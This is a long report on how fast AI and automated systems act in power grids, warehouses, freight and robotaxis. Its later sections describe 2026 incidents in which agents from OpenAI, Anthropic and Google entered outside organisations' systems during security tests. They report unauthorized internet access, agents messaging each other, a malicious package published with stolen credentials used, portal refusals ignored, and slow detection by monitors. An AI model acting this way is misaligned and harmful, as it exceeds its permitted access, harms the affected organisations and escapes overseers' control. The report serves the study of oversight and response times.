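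Haufe's *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten*, an article from a German specialist publisher, distinguishes systems that can only read data from those that can also write it. A Fraunhofer institute has presented an AI agent for grid control rooms, but the agent has read-only access in its pilots. A planning tool on trial at a German distribution company can also write data. It requests missing documents by itself and enters what it finds into the company's planning data, and staff then check the entries.

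ERCOT manages about 90% of Texas's electricity demand, and its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists its uses of machine learning. Two tools forecast the charge in the state's grid batteries and the demand from large flexible customers, from two hours to a week ahead. Staff use the forecasts to spot and analyse problems.

ERCOT was also developing a tool to find errors in market prices, most of which come from faulty data fed into the dispatch software. ERCOT's existing checks are slow, and some errors could go undetected for over six months.

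California ISO's *2025 Year in Review* mentions that the grid operator is trying out a language-model system called Genie on planned maintenance requests. Its developer, OATI, spent several months listening to more than 200 of the operator's staff before adapting the models to the operator's records and procedures. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, Genie is meant to reduce the work around each request and doesn't make predictions.

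Advice could have more influence in an emergency. NLR, an American national laboratory, is developing eGridGPT, which combines language models with grid simulations to advise control-room staff. NLR's slides, *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), give the example of 1,000 alarms an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Nobody can investigate alarms at that rate, so an operator would have to rely on the software's summary. ERCOT has suggested that language models could recommend when to cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid. A person would still give the order, but with only a minute to decide, they would probably follow the recommendation. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

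### Faster studies for new power stations

AI agents have gone furthest in grid planning. Before a power station can connect to the grid, engineers have to study how it would affect the network. PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in the eastern United States, received 811 applications for the first round of a new process and accepted 715 for study. It uses HyperQ, a tool from Tapestry, a project of Google's parent company Alphabet, to read applications of up to 6,000 pages and flag errors within minutes. Such checks normally take weeks, according to Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog*.

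Duke Energy, a large American utility, uses agents from Amazon Web Services (AWS) to prepare data and run parts of its interconnection studies in the simulation software its engineers already use. AWS claims the agents have cut data preparation from about two weeks to hours, as T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies* reports. Engineers direct the studies and make the final decisions.

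These savings are small compared with the whole wait. American projects that began operating in 2025 had spent a median of more than five years in the connection process, so two weeks is less than 1% of it. The effect on the queue could be larger, because the agents free some of the time of qualified engineers, who are scarce. PJM is still evaluating what HyperQ achieves. PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026) puts the new study process at one to two years and reports that 51 GW of projects already have signed agreements. Developers have abandoned many of these projects or are waiting for state permits and equipment. An AI system that needed a new power station, for instance to run more computers, would face the same delays, which faster paperwork does little to shorten.

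### Software that acts

Local electricity networks have software that does more than advise. Many use automatic fault isolation, which works roughly like this:

1. A branch falls on a street's power line, and a switch cuts the power.
2. The switch closes again briefly, in case the branch has fallen clear.
3. If the fault is still there, software compares readings along the line to find the damaged section.
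4. It opens the switches on either side of that section.
5. It closes another switch so that a neighbouring line can supply the undamaged homes.
6. A crew repairs the damaged section. (Human step.)

The first five steps can finish before a customer has time to report the fault. They follow fixed rules, so a network company can automate them without giving a learning system any control.

Home batteries, car chargers and thermostats can also work together in a fleet, often called a virtual power plant. A company called an aggregator controls the devices over the internet and sells their combined effect to a utility or an electricity market. The owner agrees once, usually in return for a payment, and may keep some charge in reserve. As with a payment mandate, that one approval covers all the aggregator's later commands. On a hot evening, for example, the aggregator's software chooses which batteries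 to discharge and sends the commands.

In the table, software "acts" if it changes equipment without a person approving each change.

| Software | Stage | Advises or acts |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT's battery and demand forecasts | In use by August 2025 | Advises |
| ERCOT's price-error detection | In development in August 2025 | Advises |
| California's Genie | Pilot | Assists with maintenance requests |
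| eGridGPT | Research | Advises |
| HyperQ at PJM | In use, under evaluation | Advises |
| AWS agents at Duke Energy | In use | Prepare and run studies; engineers decide |
| Automatic fault isolation | Established | Acts |
| Aggregators' control of home devices | In commercial use | Acts |

The tools built on language models are all in the first group. Most of the software that acts predates them, and its rules are easier to test.

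### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed and more than 50 million people lost power. Investigators identified no cause involving AI, but the blackout is a well-documented example of how little time people have to respond once a disturbance spreads. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate.

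The collapse times below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises that report. The recovery times come from ENTSO-E (2025) and Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025). All times are local.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 and 12:19 | Two episodes of oscillation begin, each lasting a few minutes |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points in Spain |
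| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, cutting off 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW starts to disconnect across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The system collapses completely |
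| 12:44 | The first line from France is live again |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is back |
| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is back |
| 07:00 | 99.95% of Spanish demand has power |

The collapse took 27 seconds from the first major disconnection, and 84 seconds from the time voltage began to rise.

High voltage drove the failure. In an alternating-current grid, some power, called reactive power, only moves back and forth between lines and equipment. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Under Spanish rules, wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, so when their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. Protective equipment then disconnected some plants, which removed more absorption and pushed the voltage higher for the rest. It disconnected some of them sooner than the rules allowed because its settings were wrong,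 so this fast, well-tested layer of the grid also contributed to the failure.

Shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, can lower high voltage, but only about 58% of their capacity was in use at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when voltage dipped during the oscillations, and the grid collapsed before they could reconnect them by hand. The automatic emergency plans started on time. They cut off customers when frequency falls, which is the right response to a shortage of generation but couldn't stop a cascade driven by high voltage.

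The panel recommends controlling the reactors automatically. Manual switching was slow, nobody relied on that delay to prevent harm, and removing it would make the grid safer. Once the cascade in Spain began, no human steps slowed it, and only the response depended on slow manual work. An AI failure that started such a cascade would leave people no more time to respond than they had in Spain.

Operators did have an earlier chance to intervene. Voltage had been varying more than usual since the morning, and the first oscillation came half an hour before the collapse. Operators in Spain and France saw the oscillations and damped them by cutting exports and reconnecting lines. These steps worked, but they also raised the voltage, helping to create a second problem that the operators couldn't see. The trade site Digital Substation reports that investigators could not fully reconstruct the oscillations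 afterwards because the grid had too few high-resolution sensors.

One blackout can't show how fast grid failures usually develop. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the event as Europe's worst blackout in over 20 years and the first of its kind, so it is closer to an extreme case than a typical one. British engineers writing for the energy regulator in IET's *Voltage management first report for Ofgem* think a similar event is less likely in Britain, but that the underlying risk is real.

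### Fifteen hours to restart

Spain's transmission grid took about 2,000 times as long to restore as it had taken to collapse. Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start. A few can start without it, which is called a black start, and operators then connect customers to them gradually to keep supply and demand in balance. Portugal's two black-start stations succeeded at 16:11 and 17:26, after failed attempts. Several Spanish regions also could not restart by themselves and had to wait for power from their neighbours.

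Part of the delay was avoidable. Phone systems failed at power stations and local network companies, although the national operators' systems kept working. Rooftop solar panels that nobody could control also made it harder to keep the restarted areas stable. The panel recommends black-start tests at least every three years and phone systems that can run for 24 hours without outside power or public networks, but compliance is voluntary.

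These tests matter for automation too, because operators fall back on manual control when software fails. Manual control works only if staff still know how to run the grid by hand and can reach one another. A headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and sees a risk in "growing dependency". Operators who get used to following a system's advice may be slower to manage without it.

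### Separate networks and limited access

People can't check each action in the fast layers, so protection depends on deciding in advance who and what can send a command. Grid companies usually keep control systems on a separate network, with only a few monitored connections to their office computers and the internet, so an AI agent that handles a planner's email should have no way to open a circuit breaker.

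U.S. law requires some of this. The critical infrastructure standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) apply to the high-voltage grid and larger power stations. They require companies to sort their control systems by how much harm a failure could do, limit access to people who need it, monitor the boundaries of the network and plan for recovery. These controls are deliberate and fail closed, meaning that someone without permission doesn't get in.

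The standards also slow the adoption of AI, though they weren't written to do so. Many AI systems run on cloud computers owned by another company, and ERCOT notes that NERC's definitions may need revising before grid operators can put their critical systems there. ERCOT lists this among its obstacles to using machine learning, along with poor data and a shortage of trained staff. An operator could buy its own powerful computers instead, but ERCOT worries about the cost. If NERC relaxes the definitions, AI will face one less obstacle to entering control rooms, and any protection the obstacle gave would need a rule written to provide it. A simple rule would let a cloud-based model read control-room data but not send commands.

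### When the power station is 71,000 batteries

NERC's standards mostly leave out devices in homes, because each one is too small to matter to the high-voltage grid. But when one company controls a fleet of home batteries, a faulty software update could switch them all at once. If each battery can supply 5 kW, 71,000 of them add up to 355 MW, as much as Spain lost in the first major disconnection. The fleet may be run by a software team that has never worked on a grid, without the control room, trained staff and regulator that a large power station has.

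Leaving small devices without remote control is also risky. In Spain, many rooftop solar systems disconnected as the voltage rose, and grid operators could neither see nor control most of them. The panel recommends giving operators a real-time view of such devices and requiring new solar panels to stay connected through brief periods of high voltage. A real-time view gives operators more time to respond. If the same connections can also carry commands, an operator trying to stop a cascading failure can control more devices, but so can an AI agent that makes a mistake.

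Some limits can be built into the devices themselves. British regulations from 2021 normally require a home car charger to wait a random time of up to ten minutes before it starts or changes its charging, so that thousands of chargers don't switch together. Owners can override the delay. It doesn't inconvenience most drivers, needs no human supervision, and turns a sudden jump in demand into a gradual change that the grid's automatic controls can follow. The same delay would hinder batteries that have to respond within seconds to keep the grid's frequency steady. For those, a company could instead cap how much power a single command can switch and require a second person to approve anything larger.

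## Driverless freight, warehouses and ports

Delivering goods takes time because people or machines have to store, pack and carry them. Software now makes many of the decisions along the way, but people still do much of the lifting and driving. The table follows a parcel that arrives from overseas and passes through a retailer's highly automated warehouse.

| Stage | Who or what decides | Who or what moves the goods |
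|---|---|---|
| Unloading the ship | Software plans where each container goes | Crane operators; automated machines at some ports |
| Customs | Software ranks containers by risk; officers choose which to open | Nobody until customs releases the container |
| Truck yard | Dispatchers, helped by software | Mostly drivers |
| Long-distance road | Dispatchers, helped by software | Drivers; driverless trucks on a few American routes |
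| Placing stock | Software | Robots and employees |
| Picking the item | Software | Mostly employees; some robotic arms |
| Packing and sorting | Software | Machines and employees |
| Delivery to the door | Software plans the route | Mostly drivers; drones for some small parcels |

An agent that orders from such a retailer sets off this chain without having to plan any of it. Pickers and drivers mostly follow instructions on a screen and have little reason to ask what an order is for.

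### Inside Amazon's warehouses

Amazon announced its millionth robot in June 2025, with the fleet spread across more than 300 sites. In October 2026 the total was still "over a million", according to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026). The company had about 1.58 million employees at the end of 2025, but that includes staff outside its warehouses, as IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) points out.

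Most of the robots only carry things. Amazon describes how Hercules, a low wheeled robot, brings a set of shelves to an employee, who takes out the ordered item. A machine then measures the order and makes a bag to fit it. A robotic arm called Robin sorts the finished packages, and another called Cardinal loads them into carts. A robot called Proteus then takes the carts to the loading dock.

Picking single items is harder. Amazon has only a few thousand arms that can grasp products or packages, less than 1% of its robots, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026). One of them, Vulcan, has force sensors that detect contact. In the first three months of 2025, it tried to pick 5,157 items from crowded shelves and succeeded 90.9% of the time. But about 19.4% of requests went to people because Vulcan couldn't plan a way to pick the item. If both figures describe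 the same set of requests, Vulcan completed about 73% of them. Each failure can also send the shelves on an extra trip to an employee.

Amazon expects to more than double its number of robot arms in 2026 but not to use Vulcan more widely until 2027. Internal documents described in Fortune's *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (2025) included a goal of automating 75% of operations and an estimate that robots would let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 Americans by 2027. Amazon replied that the documents reflected one team's ideas and that reports had taken them out of context, according to Business News This Week's *Long-Term Employment Outlook for Amazon Employees in the Robot Era*.

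Robots can also affect how attentive the remaining workers are. A study using records from 2016 to 2019 found 40% fewer severe injuries at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its conventional ones, but 77% more minor ones. The researchers found evidence that faster work contributed to the minor injuries, and one of them, Brad Greenwood, warned that robots can "dictate the pace of work". A picker keeping up with a machine probably has less time to question an odd combination of items.

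### Driverless trucks in the American South

Aurora, a self-driving company, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without human drivers in April 2025. The company reports that its trucks had driven 100,000 driverless miles by that October and 250,000 by January 2026 (Aurora, 2026). A full-time long-haul driver covers roughly 100,000 miles a year, so 250,000 miles is about two and a half years of work for one driver.

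By February 2026 Aurora had ten routes, counting each direction separately. The longest runs about 1,000 miles between Fort Worth and Phoenix and takes 15 hours. A lone driver going at the same speed would need about 25 and a half hours, because US law requires a half-hour break after eight hours of driving and a 10-hour rest after 11, as Jacobs explains in *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route*. The rest rule is a deliberate safeguard against tired driving, and software doesn't need it because it doesn't get tired.

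Trucks described as driverless may still carry a person. In early 2026 Aurora had 30 trucks, ten of which ran fully driverless, and many still carried an observer because truck makers such as Paccar required one. FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* describes how Aurora got around this requirement by fitting its equipment to trucks from another manufacturer, International, which didn't require an observer, and running those without one.

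Aurora planned to have more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026. In late October, its managers said late parts and quality checks had slowed assembly, but they aimed to reach their target production rate by early December, according to finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026). Aurora reports that weather also constrained its driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025, before new software allowed the trucks to drive in rain, fog and strong wind.

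The law requires some steps that assume a human driver. When a truck breaks down, American rules require the driver to put warning triangles on the road. VnExpress' *Aurora mở rộng tuyến xe tải tự hành đến Texas* reports that in October 2025 the federal regulator gave driverless trucks a renewable three-month permission to use flashing lights on the cab instead. In a letter quoted in Land Line's *Driverless trucks surpass 100,000 miles in Texas* (2025), a truckers' association objects that federal reporting on driverless vehicles is mostly voluntary, so the public can't judge how safe they are.

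### The rest of a trucker's job

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor quote the sociologist Karen Levy on how much truckers do besides driving. She expected software to take over highway driving long before most of their other tasks.

| Task in Levy's account | Who or what does it for a driverless truck |
|---|---|
| Highway driving | Software, on approved routes |
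| Keeping food at the right temperature | Sensors and automatic refrigeration; a technician if it fails |
| Securing the load and inspecting the truck | Mostly staff at the terminal |
| Guarding the goods | Cameras and tracking; people respond to an alarm |
| Repairs | Technicians |
| Loading and unloading | Mostly people, with some machines |
| Moves within a yard | Mostly drivers, though companies are trying driverless yard trucks |
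| Paperwork | Increasingly software |
| Talking to customers | Mostly people |

Her prediction has been right so far. According to Aurora, the haulage company Value Truck plans to use Aurora's software on two long routes and keep its own drivers for local freight. In February 2026, a person still supervised Aurora's deliveries to customers' sites.

Many of the human steps have therefore moved to the start and end of the journey. Loading staff can still notice a leaking drum or a broken seal before the truck leaves. If a drum starts to leak an hour into the drive, there may be no one close enough to smell it until the truck reaches Phoenix.

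### How often robotaxis ask for help

There is better data on self-driving taxis than on trucks because California requires the taxis' operators to report to a regulator. Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) reports that Waymo, the largest American operator, completed 4.08 million rides in the state and drove 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026.

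Its cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times, or about once every 206 miles. In remote assistance, a person looks at the car's camera images and answers a question or suggests a path, such as a way around a badly parked lorry. The car's software still drives, so this isn't teleoperation.

That is about 73 requests an hour across California. If each took two minutes, two or three people would be handling requests at any moment, although a company needs many more to cover busy periods. In February 2026, Waymo told a US senator that about 70 assistants were on duty at a time worldwide for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

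The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so Waymo's software had not become noticeably less dependent on help. Cars also send requests for help when they are empty, and 47.9% of the miles were driven without a passenger, up from 41.1%. The human work therefore grows with the distance driven, even when the number of rides doesn't.

If the connection fails, a driverless car has to stop safely by itself. This protects the passenger, but many stopped cars can block a street. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but many first sent a request for staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Staff could not answer the requests as fast as they arrived, cars stood still at junctions, and Waymo suspended its service. A small team can support a large fleet only if the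 cars need help at different times.

### Two decades to start, then months to spread

Self-driving is one of the best tests of the friction argument because it is physical, dangerous and old enough to have a track record. In 2004 the US military research agency DARPA held a driverless race across the Mojave Desert, and no vehicle got further than about seven of the 142 miles. In 2007 six vehicles finished a course through mock city streets. In 2009 Google started the self-driving project that became Waymo, which opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

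Expansion has been much faster. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo launched in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on 1 September 2026, bringing its total to 13 metropolitan areas. It had served five a year earlier. In California, it gave 1.53 million rides in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. At that rate, monthly rides there would double in about 20 months.

Growth has been uneven, though. Waymo's weekly rides in California peaked at about 330,000 in April, fell to an average of 288,000 in July and August, and reached 357,000 in September, only 8% above the April peak. The dip coincided with Waymo keeping its cars off freeways for more than two months.

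Aurora also expanded quickly after a slow start. Founded in 2017, it took eight years to open its first driverless route, then had ten within a year. It can now map a new route after a person drives it once, with software doing most of the remaining work. Developing the first vehicle that can do a job safely may take decades, but that is a poor guide to how long it will take to add the thousandth.

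In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan argues that real-world learning limits the speed of AI. He says convincing simulations, or skills that carried over well from games to open-ended tasks, would count against this view. Cotra objects that regulation and public preferences won't hold back harmful uses the way they hold back helpful ones.

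The history of self-driving lends some support to Cotra's objection. By 2007, vehicles could already navigate a mock town. Much of the work over the next 13 years went into making them safe enough for public streets, and someone who didn't care about crashes could have skipped it. The two-decade timeline is therefore good evidence of how slowly careful companies deploy a dangerous machine, but much weaker evidence of how long a reckless or malicious user would have to wait.

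### One instruction, many vehicles

Dispatch software can get more work out of a fleet without adding machines. Amazon's Hercules robots steer around obstacles on their own but take overall direction from central planning software. Amazon says DeepFleet, a set of AI models that manages robot traffic, cuts the fleet's travel time by 10%. If the robots did nothing but travel, that would be equivalent to adding about 110,000 robots to a fleet of one million.

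A mistake in central control can reach every vehicle at once, as it can with a fleet of home batteries. If a dispatch program wrongly sends 1,000 vans to the same bridge, some human drivers will phone the office when they see the queue, and others will turn round. Driverless vans may keep arriving until someone in the control room notices, because each van's sensors detect only ordinary traffic.

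The same control can help people respond. When Waymo decided to stop using freeways, it could change the instructions for the whole fleet without persuading thousands of drivers. Central dispatch lengthens the response window if the people in charge notice the problem and still control the software, and shortens it if they don't. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise the danger of one deployer controlling too much and argue for spreading control among many organisations.

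Robots are also starting to make some dispatch decisions. The next version of Amazon's Proteus robot will take instructions in ordinary language and work out the priority, route and timing, according to Warehouse Automation's *Amazon Unveils Next-Generation of Robots*. Amazon was still testing it in laboratories in June 2026 and planned to introduce it in Europe in the first half of 2027. An AI agent with access to the robot could instruct it the same way an employee would.

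### Delays that people defend

Port automation has existed for decades but has not spread everywhere. In 1993, Rotterdam opened a terminal with driverless container carriers and automated stacking cranes. At many automated terminals, a person still operates the ship's crane from a control room, and dockworkers fasten and unfasten the containers on deck by hand.

The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts, went on strike for three days in October 2024, partly over automation. Its 2025 contract bars fully automated terminals and requires employers to negotiate over new technology. Dockworkers are an organised group that can close the ports to defend their jobs, whereas most of the incidental inefficiencies that slow AI action have no such group to defend them.

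The union is protecting jobs, so the contract doesn't require anyone to look for suspicious cargo. Customs does that, using a system designed to catch smugglers. Shippers must normally send American customs the details of a container at least 24 hours before it is loaded onto a ship bound for the United States, and faster cranes don't shorten this notice period. Software uses the details to identify risky containers, and officers open only a small share of the total, so a convincing false description may get a container through.

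Rules requiring human operators are harder to maintain when companies can operate elsewhere. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person aboard heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Aurora had chosen to start in Texas, which had no such requirement. Drone companies have less choice, because American aviation rules apply nationwide and normally require a pilot to keep the drone in sight. Companies such as Zipline, which passed a million deliveries worldwide in 2024, need special permission to fly beyond the pilot's sight. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed rules that would make such flights routine, with one person supervising several drones.

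A port can't relocate to avoid the dockworkers' rule against automation, so that rule may last longer than a truck maker's requirement for an observer. But the dockworkers' contract expires on 30 September 2030, and employers can then ask for the automation it now forbids.

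## How quickly people notice and respond

A slow delivery helps people stop a harmful order only if somebody notices the problem and can act before the order arrives. Between April and July 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accessed outside organisations' computer systems without permission. The dates of these incidents show how long people took to notice and respond.

| Event | Discovery | Disclosure | Containment |
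|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, about 13 July; OpenAI traces it to its own agents, 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July | Hugging Face ends the agents' access, 13 July; OpenAI starts shutting down the test, 20 July |
| An OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal, 18 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | To the government, 10 September; to the public, late September | The agency takes the portal offline, 15 September |
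| Anthropic's Claude models enter the systems of three organisations, from April | Anthropic, 24 July | To the organisations, from 27 July; to the public, 30 July | Anthropic stops all its cybersecurity tests, 23 July |
| Google's Gemini enters the systems of three companies, May | Google hears from the firm that ran the test, end of July | To the public, 18 September | Gemini stops by itself each time, according to Google |

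Most of these dates come from the organisations themselves. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, counts the first attack from 9 July, when the agents were active online but not yet inside Hugging Face's production systems. The Medicare dates are the best documented, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages at a senator's request. These records show that the breach happened in the early hours of 19 June, when it was still 18 June in San Francisco.

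The damage was limited in every case. At Hugging Face, the agents were looking for answers to a security test. They carried out about 17,600 actions in four and a half days, or about one every 22 seconds, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. They gained control of several groups of servers, but the only customer content they reached was a set of answers to security challenges. In Australia, the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it reached patient records. The most serious Claude incident exposed several hundred rows of a real company's data. Google says Gemini did no damage.

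### Months without anyone noticing

Hugging Face noticed its intruder within about two days. Discovery took up to 55 days for the Medicare portal, two to three months for Gemini, and at least 85 days for the earliest Claude incident. With delays like these, the ten-day order in the earlier example would have arrived long before anyone knew something was wrong.

Those three discoveries also depended on the first one. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 test runs, and it had found its three incidents by the next day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Irregular, an Israeli start-up that ran the tests involved for both Anthropic and Google, alerted Google after learning of the OpenAI case. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review it started after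 Hugging Face. If Hugging Face had missed its intruder, the other incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer.

Most of the organisations that the agents entered didn't notice. By 30 July, Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three that its agents had entered, and neither had detected anything. Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal, learned of the breach from OpenAI. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had clearly told the agent "no". Nobody at the agency seems to have noticed those refusals at the time.

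Typical delays may be longer than these, because the table can't include incidents that nobody has found. OpenAI and Anthropic also kept detailed records of their agents' work and had a reason to search them, while a criminal running a model on private computers would have no such reason.

The incidents may make detection look harder than it is, because the companies were mostly testing what their models could do and had switched off safeguards that they use in their products. OpenAI later ran its product monitoring on some of the recordings and says the monitoring would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Anthropic says that watching the test logs in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner. Much of the delay therefore came from how the companies monitored their tests, and they can remove it.

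### Warnings before the intrusion

OpenAI had several earlier chances to act. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw that an agent was exchanging messages with other agents and had internet access that OpenAI hadn't allowed. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test. The on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

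On 4 July the agents' activity brought down a shared service. Responders then found that agents had taken control of the service, so OpenAI took it offline and added restrictions. OpenAI resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

People therefore had at least two weeks to respond before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise how significant the agents' messages to one another were, and concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. People saw something odd, investigated it and underestimated it, which left the agents free to continue. The earlier calculation doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that a person either recognises a problem or misses it.

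This account of the warnings comes from OpenAI itself. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent review, but OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI was also slow to connect the intrusion with its own agents. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about other activity inside OpenAI led to the investigation that revealed the connection.

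Hugging Face was faster, but it also lost time. Its software, which uses language models to sort security alerts, identified the attack by linking several weak signals. But the software didn't treat the alert as critical, so it didn't page the on-call staff immediately, and the intrusion took place over a weekend. The company says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that a serious alert will now reach somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

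Hugging Face then asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, but the models' safety guardrails blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and ran it on their own computers. They finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Automation can therefore speed up the response as well as the attack if defenders have a suitable tool ready.

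### Telling the people affected

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses the released documents to trace what happened after OpenAI found the Medicare incident (Australian time):

- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team records the incident.
- **10 September, 2.42am:** OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security flaws.
- **11 September, 2.12pm:** Services Australia's staff see the email during a daily check.
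- **14 September:** After the weekend, staff begin testing whether the flaw is real.
- **15 September, 6pm:** Having confirmed it, the agency takes the portal offline.
- **19 September:** The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear about the breach.

The agency took just over five and a half days to act on the email, longer than the four days assumed in the earlier example. The agency might have acted sooner if the email had reached a named official. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, admitted that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it received hoaxes.

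The longer delay was the 29 days between OpenAI's record and its email. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI's new reporting rules also put cases involving other organisations on what it calls a Slow Track, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. A public announcement could help attackers find a flaw before the owner has fixed it, which is a good reason to delay the announcement but not to delay telling the owner.

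Google told the three affected companies but not the public. It confirmed the incidents only after the Wall Street Journal reported them, about seven weeks after Irregular had told Google. In The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google says it saw no need to announce them publicly because its model had caused no damage. That makes some sense if disclosure is meant only to help the victims, but it can also prompt other companies to look for incidents of their own. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had published what happened at Hugging Face. Keeping a harmless incident quiet may therefore delay the discovery of a harmful one at another company.

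### A maintainer who refused

In another case, a human step worked as the friction argument predicts. In an August 2026 report, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, describes a human maintainer refusing malicious code. A maintainer decides which proposed changes go into a software project, so the code stays out if the maintainer refuses or doesn't answer.

In one of the Claude incidents, Claude published a malicious package to a public software registry with no such person in the way, believing that the registry was part of its test. The registry's automatic security checks removed the package after about an hour, much faster than most of the human responses in the table. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it, and Claude had used one company's credentials to get further into that company's systems.

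A lack of money also slowed Claude but didn't stop it. Claude tried several ways to fund one step of its plan, and when they all failed, it found a free alternative.

The maintainer's refusal is a single case, so it can't show how often maintainers catch malicious code. Maintainers have some advantages over the Claude Code testers who approved dangerous commands. They usually know the project well and have to maintain the code they accept. But approval fatigue could affect them too if AI agents sent them fifty proposals a day.

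### Stopping a test and agreeing to slow down

Once people recognised a serious problem, they could stop an individual test quickly. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day its review began. OpenAI began containing its agents within about a day of the 19 July alert.

Shutting down the models took longer. OpenAI's teams reported on 23 July that they had stopped all work using the family of research models behind most of the intrusion. The company ended training and use of the main model on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down one more version it had since found. Even inside one company, full containment took nine days from the discovery that its agents were involved.

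Broader pauses took weeks to arrange. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI paused development for two weeks. Axios reported on 26 August that some model work was still on hold and that OpenAI had delayed the release of its Astra model. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) says Anthropic's incidents also led to a temporary halt in training. The intrusions had ended long before these pauses, so the pauses could only help prevent new ones.

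Each company could make those decisions alone. In mid-September, almost eight weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him, but President Donald Trump had rejected limits on AI development, saying he was more worried about losing America's lead over China, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). The Australian government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

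The time needed to reach agreement matters most when no single organisation can stop the problem. A company can cancel a harmful order placed by its own agent. But if many people are running copies of a model on their own computers, dozens of companies and several governments may have to act together. Judging by the 2026 incidents, they would still be arguing after two months. They might agree sooner after a disaster that hurt people, since the limited damage in the 2026 incidents made it easier to wait.

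### Whether people would notice a physical chain sooner

None of these incidents involved large physical harm, so they are indirect evidence about an agent that orders chemicals or machine parts. A chain of physical steps would give people some better chances to notice. It might have ten steps spread over several weeks, instead of thousands of actions over a few days. Somebody has to find room for a delivery and may ask who ordered it. Staff may also see that an order makes no sense, as the baristas in Stockholm did with the eggs.

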